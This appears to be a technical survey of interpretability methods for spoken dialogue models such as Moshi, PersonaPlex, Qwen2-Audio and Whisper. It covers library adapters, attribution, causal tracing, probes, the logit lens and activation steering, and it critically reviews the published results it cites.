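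To measure the edit's effect, the researcher can run the conversation twice with the same random seed, once with `BETA` set to 0. The two runs should match until frame 18. After that, they can differ because the edit reaches later frames through attention or because Moshi has picked different tokens. Forcing the second run to use the first run's tokens removes the token differences, so any remaining difference in the scores comes from the edited activation.

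Running the finished conversation through Moshi again without the hook would not reproduce the edited activations, because the second pass would have the altered tokens but not the edit. The user's side of the conversation is a fixed recording, so if the edit makes Moshi start talking over the question, the recorded user will keep talking and the later part of the conversation may become unrealistic.

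### What an adapter for Moshi would require

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires an adapter to define the model's settings, a map from its modules to the shared names, and any changes to its weights. For Moshi, the settings are easy to define, and so is most of the map for the backbone, whose 32 layers can become `blocks` and whose text output layer can become the unembedding matrix. The 17 token vectors need more care, because the hooks should fire both before and after Moshi adds them together.

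A first version of the adapter could treat the depth transformer as a single unit, with hooks on its input and output. TransformerLens's adapters already do this for some image encoders. To expose the depth transformer's internal activations, the adapter would need a second stack of layers, with different weights for each of the eight audio tokens. Mimi could stay outside the adapter, just as the developers chose not to map the image tokenizer of Emu3, a model that generates both text and image tokens.

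TransformerLens can fold a normalisation layer into the next weight matrix, multiplying the layer's scaling factors into that matrix to simplify later analysis. This step is optional and could easily introduce errors. In Moshi, for example, both the text output layer and the depth transformer use the backbone's final state. If folding adjusted only the text output layer, the text could stay correct while the voice changed.

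Folding caused a similar problem in Trinity-Nano, a text model, raising its loss (a measure of prediction error) from 2.34 to 10.87 even though several other tests passed. The fault had not shown up in a tiny model with random weights, and TransformerLens's developers noticed it only when they tested the real one. Larson made folding optional in version 3.0, and an adapter for Moshi should probably disable it at first.

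Testing may take longer than writing the adapter. When TransformerLens gained support for Mamba, a kind of language model that doesn't use attention, the usual test suite relied on too many assumptions about transformers to be useful. TransformerLens's documentation lists 81 separate tests for the two Mamba adapters. An adapter for Moshi would need tests that use recordings, compare streaming with a single pass, and check that editing the user's stream doesn't change the other streams' inputs.

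An experienced contributor might finish an adapter for the backbone in a few days. Adding the depth transformer, streaming and dialogue could take one or two months. These are guesses, since the developers don't publish their hours. Simple adapters are taking less time to write, though. In July 2026, TransformerLens's developers were adding dozens of them in one batch, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 credited as a co-author. Many were quick because the models resembled ones that already had adapters. Audio Flamingo 3, for example, uses the same module names as Qwen2-Audio. The library has no adapter for a model similar to Moshi, but PersonaPlex could reuse most of an adapter written for Moshi.

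A speech group wouldn't need to wait for the maintainers, because TransformerLens can load adapters from separate packages. However, the wrapped Hugging Face code controls the loop over layers, so TransformerLens can't start a run at layer 20 with saved activations. An experiment that edits layer 20 hundreds of times has to recompute the layers below it each time.

### Are plain hooks enough?

One could argue that none of this is necessary. The example above is about 20 lines long and needs no library beyond PyTorch and the model's own code. Glazer and colleagues published their study of Qwen2-Audio in 2025, before TransformerLens had an adapter for it. Researchers have also left Moshi's backbone largely unexplored, even though nnsight has been able to trace any PyTorch model that whole time.

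Speech interpretability research can start before Moshi has an adapter. A researcher who can program in PyTorch can already read and change any activation in it, which is enough for a single study of that model.

Better tools matter more when researchers want to compare models or reuse each other's code. The change in Transformers 4.54 affected experiments on ordinary text models, which have far more users than speech models and so more people to notice a bug. In a speech model, a hook that is off by one frame still produces plausible numbers. If one team finds that Moshi registers a whisper one frame (80 milliseconds) before PersonaPlex does, the difference could come from the models or from how the team counted frames.

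An adapter alone wouldn't prevent that mistake, because TransformerLens doesn't represent frames or audio streams. A small library built on nnsight or plain hooks might be more useful. It could convert seconds to positions in each model, label the streams and codebooks, replay a conversation with fixed tokens, and run the click test automatically. Someone could start with Moshi and Qwen3-Omni, which differ enough to show whether the design works for more than one kind of model.

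The history of TransformerLens suggests that both a lack of tools and a lack of researchers limit interpretability research. Neel Nanda wrote the library after leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on interpretability, because he was frustrated with the public tools available. Many papers on text models have since used it, so good tools probably do bring in more research. But its documentation also gives "there aren't enough people!" as a reason that open problems remain unsolved. That refers to interpretability in general, but it applies quite well to research on Moshi.

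## Tracing outputs back to the audio: attribution and activation patching

If Moshi answers "Yes, it's locked" in a hushed voice, a researcher may want to know which part of the question caused that. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it affects the output. Activation patching does the same for parts of the network. Researchers have used both on models that take in speech, but nearly always to explain a label or text, not a spoken reply.

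### Gradients and masks

Gradient methods estimate how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly. For an output score F, the simplest method, saliency, uses the derivative ∂F/∂x_i. Integrated gradients moves from a baseline x′, such as silence, to the real input x in small steps and averages the derivatives along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i between x′ and x

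Perturbation methods change part of the input and run the model again. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) masks one spoken word at a time and gives it the score

r(x_i) = f(y = k | x) − f(y = k | x without x_i)

where f is the probability of class k. If a model is 90% sure that a question is about home security, and 40% sure once "locked" is masked, the word scores 0.5.

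Masking one word at a time can miss redundancy, because "door" might be enough by itself when "locked" is gone. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a segment's effect over many combinations of masked segments. Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimated them for yes-or-no questions about 10-second scenes of everyday sounds. They then calculated

D = share of attribution on the relevant sound ÷ share of the clip that the sound occupies

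A sound that fills 20% of the clip and receives 50% of the attribution has a D of 2.5. In the five models tested, attribution was concentrated on the right sound for most wrong answers, so high attribution to a sound doesn't show that the model interpreted it correctly.

Masking also takes many runs. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead added up the attention that a model's later layers give to each second of audio while the model writes a sentence. On Qwen2.5-Omni, this recovered 77% of the effect found by masking each second in turn, which needed 17 extra runs per question. But attention is an uncertain guide to what a model uses. *Inherited Heads* (2026) ranked attention heads in two ways, by how much they attend and by how much their attention changes with the question. The two top-100 lists shared 69 heads in Qwen2-Audio and only 4 in Ultravox.

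### Samples, frames or words

Two seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second gives 32,000 values to score. Researchers usually choose a larger unit.

| Unit | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform sample | Exact timing | Neighbouring samples are redundant, and frequencies are hard to see |
| Spectrogram cell (one frequency band at one moment) | Pitch, harmonics, noise | Takes phonetic expertise to read |
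| Frame | Which of the model's positions matter | May contain parts of two speech sounds |
| Phoneme | Which speech sounds matter | Needs precise alignment |
| Word | Which words matter | Can't separate a word from how someone said it |

Fucci and colleagues recommend scoring the smallest units and grouping the scores afterwards, because speech recognisers may rely on stretches of audio shorter than a word. Shen and colleagues found evidence against this approach. They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a speech encoder, with nine random seeds on each of several tasks, such as identifying a speaker or the intent of a command. The nine versions for each task gave almost identical answers, so a reliable method should have highlighted the same parts of a recording in each. Shen and colleagues measured how much the top 20% of scores overlapped between versions. Random scores would overlap by about 20%.

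Integrated gradients generally did best but stayed below 50% agreement on most tasks. LIME, a perturbation method, barely beat random scores when it masked 10-millisecond pieces. Grouping fine-grained scores into words didn't help, but masking whole words produced much better agreement on intent. Some of the disagreement may be real, since the versions could have learned different cues. But a score that changes with the random seed is weak evidence about a model, so words are the better default unit when the answer depends on words.

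Whispering runs through the whole recording, so masking "locked" leaves the other four words whispered. Masking also can't restore the vibration that gives a voice its pitch, which whispered speech lacks. Shen and colleagues found no consistently reliable method for identifying a speaker or their gender, probably because those cues are also spread throughout the audio. It makes more sense to change one property of the whole recording, as researchers have done with pitch, speaking rate and background noise.

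Spectrogram cells are more useful for studying mishearings. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) explains each token that a speech recogniser or translator writes. It groups cells with similar energy, sets random groups to zero, and averages the effect on the token's probability. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) used SPES to study which acoustic cues matter in speech recognition, keeping only the top 3% of cells. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) adapted it to explain why a model chose one word over another. If a model transcribed "locked" as "blocked", this version would show which sounds made the extra "b" more likely.

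### What to put in the gap

Deleting a word from a written prompt can leave another plausible prompt, but cutting a word out of a recording shifts everything after it and leaves an abrupt join. Yan and colleagues avoid the shift by replacing each second of audio they hide with a second of silence.

But silence has a meaning in conversation. Moshi talks over nearly every pause, so if it interrupts when silence replaces "back", it may be reacting to the pause rather than the missing word. Noise isn't neutral either. Glazer and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed many non-speech sounds as coherent words, even though they could use its decoder activations to separate speech from other sounds perfectly.

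Interventions that create unnatural activations can also produce fluent output that reflects the model's training more than the recording. When Glazer and colleagues skipped the upper layers of Qwen2-Audio's encoder, the model produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, none of which contained it. The model had probably memorised the sentence from a dataset of acted emotions.

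With Moshi, masking part of the audio can also change the tokens for later parts, because Mimi's encoder uses earlier audio. Silencing "back door", for example, may change the tokens for "locked". Comparing the tokens before and after the edit would show how far the change reaches. Replacing only the tokens for "back door" would leave the other tokens unchanged, but Mimi might never produce the resulting sequence from a real recording. If silencing the audio and replacing the tokens give the same result, neither problem is likely to explain it.

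### Where codec tokens stop the gradient

Gradients reach the waveform only if the output responds smoothly to it, and Mimi's quantiser prevents this. In the worked example of residual quantisation, the latent (5, 3) became the tokens 2, 3, 1, and (5.1, 3) would give the same tokens. Because such a small change to the latent doesn't change the tokens, the derivative is zero. A large enough change makes a different codebook entry the nearest one, and the token jumps. Ordinary gradient methods would therefore return zeros or an error for every sample of the recording.

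Codec developers face the same problem in training and commonly solve it by copying the gradient past the quantiser, as if its output were the same as its input. This isn't enough for Moshi, because its backbone looks up its own vector of 4,096 numbers for each token instead of using Mimi's codebook vectors. The gradient therefore has the wrong shape to copy. A researcher could feed in a weighted average of the vectors for several nearby tokens, but Moshi never received such mixtures in training.

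Gradients can still reach Moshi's token vectors, which is enough to compare frames, codebooks and streams. Perturbation methods still work on the waveform because they need no gradient. Gradients are less of a problem in Qwen3-Omni because its Thinker receives continuous vectors from the audio encoder.

### Causal tracing in three runs

Causal tracing tests which activations can restore an answer after the researcher damages the input. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Italy is" and the expected answer is "Rome".

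1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the vectors for "Italy", so "Rome" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but copies one clean activation back in.

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* defines the indirect effect of a component C as

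IE = P(answer | corrupted input, clean C) − P(answer | corrupted input)

The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one. If the clean, corrupted and restored probabilities are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.35, the total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so restoring C recovers half of the probability that the noise removed.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a disrupted activation into a normal run. This tests whether the activation is necessary for the output, whereas restoring a normal activation tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ when two components carry the same information, because damaging only one may have no effect while restoring either one helps.

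### When "Italy" is a stretch of sound

Finding the tokens for a word such as "Italy" is harder in speech than in a written prompt, where the researcher can read them. The researcher has to locate the word with a forced aligner and convert its start and end times into token positions, as with "locked" in Moshi. This conversion assumes a constant token rate, so it fails for a tokenizer that merges repeated tokens unless the researcher records how many were merged. A token at the edge of the word may also contain part of the next word, and because speech encoders use surrounding audio, tokens outside "Italy" may still contain information about it.

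Adding noise to a prompt leaves its length unchanged, so every position has a partner. Two real recordings rarely match this well. Suppose "locked" takes five frames in an ordinary voice and seven in a whisper. Copying activations by frame number would soon put the sound of one word into another. A researcher can align the recordings word by word and, for frame i of the n frames in the target word, copy from frame

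j = ⌊(i + 0.5) × m / n⌋

of the m frames in the source word. Counting from 0, the five ordinary frames would receive whispered frames 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The stretching may itself affect the reply. Patching between two ordinary recordings of different lengths would show how much.

### Factual recall in SpiritLM

The master's thesis behind the paper on factual recall, *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models* (Modica and Landin, 2025), applied causal tracing to SpiritLM. Modica and Landin converted written factual prompts to synthetic speech and had the model complete each one in text. SpiritLM completed 73.86% of the prompts correctly when they were written and 11.00% when they were spoken. To corrupt a prompt, Modica and Landin added noise to the vectors for its subject, scaled to three times those vectors' standard deviation.

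| Model and input | Prompts | Average total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (SpiritLM's text backbone), text | 754 that SpiritLM answered from text | 51% |
| SpiritLM, text | The same 754 | 49% |
| SpiritLM, speech | The same 754 | 1.9% |
| SpiritLM, speech | 70 that it answered from speech | 16.9% |

With text, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like Llama 2. Restoring activations at the last token of the subject helped most in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, and restoring them at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect. With speech, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, though some remained around the subject. Modica and Landin conclude that speech partly activates the recall mechanism the model learned from text.

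That may be true, but the weak effects are poor evidence about the mechanism. Across the whole benchmark, SpiritLM gave the right answer an average probability of only 1.76% from clean speech, and adding noise can't reduce the probability by more than that. The 70 prompts are a fairer test. The total effect there was about nine times larger, although the indirect effects remained small.

The two maps also differ at the end of the prompt. A spoken prompt ends with a marker that switches SpiritLM to text, and restoring activations there had a strong effect. Modica and Landin left the marker out of their averaged maps because it carries no factual meaning. But the model predicts the answer from that position, so leaving it out may have hidden an effect like the one at the end of written prompts.

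They didn't trace spoken answers, citing limited time and compute. Spoken prompts averaged 63 tokens, compared with 10 for written ones, and the method restores every token at every layer. They called inference time a major bottleneck even on A100 GPUs. This is direct evidence that compute limits the field, though software is part of the problem, since they also list batching among the improvements still to make.

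Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It estimates all the indirect effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

IE ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · ∂P/∂activation

The gradient has to reach only the activation, not the waveform, so codec tokens don't get in the way.

### How audio reaches the answer in DeSTA and Qwen models

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) tested five models that take audio input and answer in text. The questions were about a speaker's gender, emotion or language, or which animal made a sound. For the corrupted run, they replaced the whole recording with silence of the same length. They then restored activations at text positions only and calculated the recovery rate, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

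In DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero through the early layers and then rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. Voxtral reached its maximum earlier than the others for emotion and gender. In every model, recovery was highest at the last token of the prompt. Some models also showed an effect at the answer options, such as "male, female".

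The method itself partly produces the peak at the last token. The model predicts its answer from that position, so restoring the final layer's clean activation there must bring back the clean answer. The layer where recovery starts to rise is more informative.

Chen and colleagues take the late rise to mean that Qwen models process text and audio separately for most of their depth, and suggest that developers might save computation in the early layers. The experiment doesn't establish this separation, because later layers in the restored run can still use information from the silent recording and overwrite the restored values. Restoring the audio positions as well would help distinguish late mixing from this overwriting.

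The route that audio information takes through the model may also depend on the task. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) found that answers to questions relied mainly on audio information passing through the prompt's tokens, whereas transcription relied strongly on a direct path from the audio. A whispered "Is the back door locked?" involves both kinds of processing, because the model has to recognise the words and detect the whisper. A map made with questions about gender might therefore show little about how the model recognises the word "locked".

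*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) used attribution patching on Qwen2-Audio and put the contribution of text at 3.29 and that of audio at 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1. If it assigned contributions by token position, audio information that had already moved into the prompt's tokens was counted as text. The ratio could then overstate how much the model ignores the voice.

### "White lice" and endless repetition

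Glazer and colleagues patched in the other direction, replacing the activations of individual components with ones recorded on white noise. They first made 700 synthetic sentences in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more likely word, such as "white lice" where the context suggested "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The team then reran these sentences with the patched activations.

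| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by patching | 136 of 153 (88.9%) | 176 of 251 (70.1%) |
| Corrected through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder holds expectations about context as well as processing sound, because disrupting it often brought back the word actually spoken. Researchers often assume that only the decoder handles context.

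The result is weaker evidence of where the error happens. If the first row counts sentences corrected on either side, at least 120 of Whisper's 153 errors could be corrected on both (130 + 126 − 136). The team also tried many components on each sentence, so some corrections may have happened by chance. Running the same interventions on the 547 sentences Whisper got right would show how often they turn a correct word into a wrong one.

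They located the cause of repetition more precisely. Whisper sometimes writes the same word hundreds of times, so the team collected 102 English and Japanese recordings prone to this. Patching activations from clean, non-repetitive speech into the cross-attention in decoder layer 23 stopped 76% of the repetitions, and patching layer 18 stopped another 13%. Targeting a single attention head in layer 18, one of 640, suppressed 78.1%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward parts had no measurable effect, so disturbing just any part of the decoder isn't enough to stop the repetition.

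Whisper's decoder receives the encoded audio through cross-attention. Moshi takes in audio as summed token vectors and has no equivalent component, so it is not obvious where this finding would apply in Moshi.

### Explaining a reply that is itself a sound

Several tools already accept audio as input. Captum is a PyTorch library of attribution methods, and shap is a Python library for Shapley values.

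| Tool or method | Audio units in these studies | What it explained |
|---|---|---|
| Captum (Shen and colleagues) | Samples, 10-millisecond pieces, spectrograms, embeddings, words | Class labels |
| shap (Morais and colleagues) | Short windows of the waveform | Yes-or-no answers in text |
| SPES | Groups of spectrogram cells | Tokens in transcripts and translations |
| OmniTrace (Yan and colleagues) | Pieces of about one second | Sentences in text answers |
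| MultimodalCausalTracer (Modica and Landin) | Speech tokens grouped by word | The next words in text |

None of these studies explained a spoken reply, and no package appears to offer this ready-made. The obstacle is deciding which number represents "the reply sounded hushed", since Captum can already attribute any number that a model computes.

One option is to compare two recordings of the same reply, one whispered and one ordinary, in the way that *The Unheard Alternative* compares two words:

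S = log p(whispered reply) / n − log p(ordinary reply) / m

Here n and m are the numbers of frames in the two replies. Qwen3-Omni suits this well because its Talker still receives continuous features from the question when the words are fixed, so a gradient of S could pass back through them to the input audio. But different codec tokens can sound almost the same, so S may change because of differences that nobody would hear.

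The other option is to let the model speak and measure the sound, for example its loudness. This needs no gradient, so it also works for Moshi. The researcher would replace one whispered word of the question at a time with the same word in an ordinary voice, force the same text in the reply, and average the loudness over several random seeds. Five words with ten seeds each, plus ten replies to the unedited question, make 60 short replies, a small job for one GPU.

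## Reading and steering the hidden states of spoken language models

Researchers have also used probes, the logit lens and steering to look for text inside speech models and to find out how full-duplex models listen while talking. Some have tested whether they can control the properties that probes detect.

### Is there a transcript inside?

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models that mix speech and text tokens in one sequence, as SpiritLM does. Each word in an interleaved training example appears as either speech or text, and the models are trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe.

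In a model built on Llama 3.2 3B, the logit lens showed mostly speech tokens in the first two layers, text tokens up to about layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last few layers. The text often matched the word in the recording. For the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens also showed "London", which was not in the recording.

Sternberg and colleagues counted a word as recovered if it ranked among the top ten candidates at any layer and any position the word covered. The logit lens recovered 62% of words, and a trained linear probe recovered 88%. This criterion is generous because it checks many layers and positions for each word, but the probe recovered only 9% of control words of similar frequency. On natural speech from seven collections, the lens recovered 72% of words and the probe 89%.

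The team also trained versions of the same model that differed only in their starting weights and training data. The table gives the share of words that the logit lens recovered.

| Starting weights | Training data | Word being spoken | Answer to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text, one third interleaved | 48.8% | 26.4% |
| Text model | Speech, text, two thirds interleaved | 49.1% | 24.0% |
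| Text model | Speech, text, five sixths interleaved | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never interleaved | 3.8% | 0% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% | 0% |
| Random | Speech and text, never interleaved | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Random | Speech, text, one third interleaved | 2.2% | 7.2% |

The architecture stayed the same, so the internal transcript depends on training. It appears only when training starts from a text model and includes some interleaved data. The collapse at five sixths is unexplained, though Sternberg and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little unmixed speech and text.

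These models receive speech as a sequence drawn from only 500 possible tokens, which probably identify speech sounds and little else. The tokens may not indicate whether the speaker is whispering, so the result doesn't show that a model with richer input would also convert everything to text.

Models with stronger internal transcripts also did better on spoken factual prompts (a rank correlation of 0.70), but starting from a text model could improve both, because a text model has already learned many facts. The transcript is also patchy. When the lens found a word at some layer, it usually found it at only one or two positions, while a typical word covered six. It sometimes produced a similar-sounding word instead, such as "line" for "lime". These gaps and errors may partly explain why SpiritLM answers many more factual prompts correctly from text than from speech.

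### Meaning in some adapters, sound in another

Many models that take in speech and answer in text use an adapter to connect a speech encoder to a language model. Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, matched each of the adapter's output vectors to the most similar token embedding in the language model. They then checked whether the tokens for a spoken word included the word itself, its translation or a related word. If not, they checked whether the tokens contained more than half of the word's sounds in the right order.

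SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which both use a Whisper encoder, often represented the meaning in English, even for languages they don't officially support. In the paper's example, the French for "died" produced the token "died", and the French for "Tuesday" produced "Sunday". Phi-4-Multimodal more often represented the sound; for example, the Italian word "desiderio" produced pieces such as "desider", "tidal" and "ir".

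Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suspect that the encoder's training explains the difference. Whisper learned to translate speech into English as well as to transcribe it, while Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder learned only to transcribe. That is plausible, but Phi-4-Multimodal is the only one of the three models without Whisper, and it also has a different language model. Their method could classify at most about half of the words, so the adapters may represent the rest in some other way.

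Billa also found a difference between Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. A probe for the characters of the transcript recovered 3% of them at the start of Ultravox's language model and 20% at the last layer. In Qwen2-Audio, it recovered about 50% at the start and 29% at the end. The logit lens showed almost the opposite pattern in Qwen2-Audio, where 0.2% of the decoded tokens matched the transcript at the start and 23% matched at layer 28.

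These results are compatible because the probe is trained to read the activations, while the lens works only if the activations already resemble the model's output. The nearest-token method instead compares the activations with the model's input embedding table. A claim that a layer "contains text" is therefore incomplete without the method used to test it.

Billa attributes the difference between the two models to cross-attention in Qwen2-Audio. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues instead describe its adapter as a small network that feeds vectors straight into the language model, which would make it fairly similar to Ultravox. They also note that Qwen2-Audio's developers trained the Whisper encoder further, and this may matter more than the architecture.

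### Does the model use the words?

Billa decoded the rough transcript from Ultravox's last layer and gave it to a separate copy of its language model. On news topics, the copy agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox (kappa of 0.94). On sentiment, agreement fell to 0.14, and the copy's accuracy was 51%, against 84% for Ultravox. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but Ultravox must judge sentiment using information missing from the decoded words.

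The erasure experiment is hard to interpret because it may have damaged the models' ability to generate text. Removing the directions that predict text reduced both models to 0% on a sentiment task with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. Billa applied the erasure while the models generated their answers as well as while they processed the audio. Erasing the directions only at audio positions would better test whether the models need an internal transcript.

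In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) provide causal evidence on a narrower question. They studied SeamlessM4T v2, a translation model with separate encoders for speech and text but a single decoder. For each of five input languages, they found the 1,000 decoder neurons that best identified the language from speech, and did the same for text. At the first output token, matching languages accounted for 57% of the overlap between the speech and text sets, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. By the sixth token, their share was 35%.

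Nakai and colleagues then looked for neurons that control the output language. They identified 2,000 for Chinese while the model was transcribing speech, and set them to their median values while it transcribed German speech. About 86% of the output tokens were then in Chinese or Japanese script. Changing the same neurons while the model repeated written German switched 32% of the tokens to those scripts. The model therefore uses some of the same neurons to choose an output language whether the input is speech or text. This doesn't show that the model first turns speech into words, and Nakai and colleagues did not examine the part that generates speech.

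The studies suggest that training largely determines whether a model forms readable words, and that the model's output affects which layers they appear in. In interleaved models, the words fade near the last layer because the models have to produce speech tokens. In Ultravox, which produces text, the words are clearest at the last layer. It is still unclear why the adapters differ. A good test would connect the same language model to two encoders that differ only in whether they learned to translate.

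### Two Moshis on the phone

In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) connected two copies of Moshi so that each received the other's audio tokens. One played a clinic's agent and the other a customer asking for a medical appointment. The team generated 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, varying the noise on the line, whether each copy was fine-tuned, and how readily it spoke. They made a copy talk more by lowering the score of its padding token.

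They recorded the backbone's last-layer state at every frame and compared the two copies using centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y each contain the states of one copy, with one row per frame. The score is 1 if the two sets have the same geometry, even if one is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Shifting one copy's states in time shows whether the match depends on timing.

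On a clear line, the similarity between the states peaked at about 0.5 when they were nearly simultaneous and fell to about 0.25 at long delays. With heavy noise, it was below 0.1 at long delays. Riera and colleagues compare the peak to the way brain activity aligns between a human speaker and listener.

A simpler explanation could account for at least part of this similarity. On a clear line, both copies process the same two audio streams with the roles reversed, so their states could match without either adjusting to the other. Playing one side of a finished conversation to a fresh copy of Moshi would help distinguish the two explanations. The recording can't respond, so any remaining similarity couldn't come from mutual adjustment.

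The team also trained small recurrent networks to predict, from earlier states up to 1.92 seconds old, when a speaker would pause and whether that speaker would then continue. The networks predicted better than chance from either copy's states, and noise made their predictions worse. But accuracy stayed above chance even at the longest delays, probably because all the conversations began with the same prompt and followed similar patterns. The researchers didn't change any activations, so the study doesn't show that Moshi uses this information to take turns.

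### Why PersonaPlex misses the first word

In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) began by applying the logit lens to PersonaPlex. When a user had just said "their" in "their pros and cons", the model's middle layers favoured "own" and "pro". The lens roughly shows how the model follows the user's words, and the model's text stream doesn't include this information.

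The team then measured how strongly each state predicted the user's speech or the model's own:

S_perc(t) = P(user's next audio token | h_t)

S_gen(t) = ½ × [P(model's audio token | h_t) + P(model's text token | h_t)]

In 100 ordinary exchanges, the first score was high in the middle layers while the user talked, and the second rose before the model answered. When the user interrupted, the first score took seven or eight frames (about 0.6 seconds) to recover, a delay the researchers call state inertia. The paper's equations compute audio probabilities with a single output matrix, but Moshi and PersonaPlex generate audio tokens in the depth transformer, so anyone repeating the measurement should check how the code computes these probabilities.

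To see whether the delay matters, Chang and colleagues wrote 100 questions that put the essential word first, such as "Banana is a red fruit, right?" They played each one five seconds into the model's answer to an earlier question and checked whether the model answered correctly and named the subject.

Their remedy is a steering vector μ, the average state during listening minus the average state during speaking. When the user starts talking, they add it to one layer for three frames:

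h_t + α × (1 − k/3) × μ, for k = 0, 1, 2

PersonaPlex and Moshi worked with layer 23 and α = 5.5, so the three frames received 5.5, 3.7 and 1.8 times the vector. Raon-SpeechChat used layer 26 and α = 1.2.

| Model | Result | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Named the subject | 74% | 40% | 72% |
| PersonaPlex | Answered correctly | 49% | 28% | 45% |
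| Moshi | Named the subject | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Moshi | Answered correctly | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Named the subject | 29% | 16% | 24% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Answered correctly | 10% | 3% | 17% |

How often a model names the subject is a more convincing measure than how often it answers correctly. Half of the questions contain a false statement, so a model that heard every word and always agreed would get 50% right, which is about what PersonaPlex scored without an interruption. The gains in naming the subject are large for PersonaPlex and Moshi, given standard errors of about five points. PersonaPlex's figures may be slightly too high because the team searched for the best layer and steering strength on the same benchmark, although the vector came from separate conversations.

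Steering also increased attention from later frames to the start of the interruption, which fits the team's explanation, state inertia. But the vector might help mainly by making the model stop talking. Researchers could test this by forcing padding tokens into Moshi's text stream at the same moment, which would silence it without directly editing its activations. If that restored the first word equally well, state inertia would be a less convincing explanation.

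In a check for side effects, scores on Full-Duplex-Bench's interruption questions stayed within the margin of error. This is reassuring, but the test is limited because many of those questions begin with filler such as "Hold on", which gives the model time to recover anyway. The method also relies on detecting when the user starts talking, which could be difficult in a noisy room.

### A readable emotion that wouldn't steer

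LAION's *What is written in the activations, and what happens when you push* (2026) reports a much less successful attempt. LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets and models, studied a voice-acting model that performs a script with a requested emotion but kept expressing it less intensely than requested. LAION wanted to know whether the model's activations represented emotion at all and, if so, whether adding more emotion to them would help.

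The probes worked well on speakers who were not in their training data. They used activations recorded while the model processed real performances. R² is the share of variation a probe explains. The baseline uses only information such as speaker, language and duration.

| Property | Best layer (of 36) | R² | Baseline R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 voice qualities, such as breathiness and pace | 12 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
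| How genuine the performance sounds | 23 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| How naturally sighs and similar sounds fit in | 22 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 40 emotions | 20 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Emotion was much less readable by the final layer, where R² was 0.26. LAION then built steering vectors from the difference between recordings that scored high and low on an emotion, and added them as the model spoke:

h ← h + α × ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

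The smallest non-zero strength that LAION tried was α = 0.5, which makes the added vector half as long as the activation. This raised the word error rate from 9% to 114%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add words that aren't in the script.) Speech also collapsed at all the other non-zero strengths, in both directions, and the measured emotion didn't increase.

In one setting, steering towards better recording quality produced unintelligible audio whose length was off by almost 14 seconds. This audio still got the highest emotion score in the experiment and a perfect reward for sounding genuine. The reward converted raw scores into percentiles based on real speech, so its results were meaningless for noise. Steering studies that rely on automatic scores should also check that the words are still intelligible.

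### Why one vector worked and the other didn't

The two experiments differed in nearly every choice that could matter.

| | PersonaPlex | LAION's voice-acting model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vector | The model's states while it listened and spoke | States while it followed recordings of other people |
| Duration | Three frames, fading out | Every frame it generated |
| Strength | 5.5 times the difference between two averages | 0.5 to 2 times the length of the current activation |
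| Moment | As the user began to talk | During the speech being judged |

The two strengths are in different units. As a fraction of the activation's length, PersonaPlex's first push is α‖μ‖/‖h‖. If μ were a twentieth as long as h, the push would be 0.28, well below any strength LAION tried. The paper's settings don't include ‖μ‖/‖h‖, but it would be easy to measure.

LAION probably steered too strongly to test the vectors properly. A random vector at α = 0.5 also ruined the speech, with a word error rate of 95%, so these tests don't establish whether a smaller push towards anger would make the model sound angrier. LAION lists weaker steering among its next steps.

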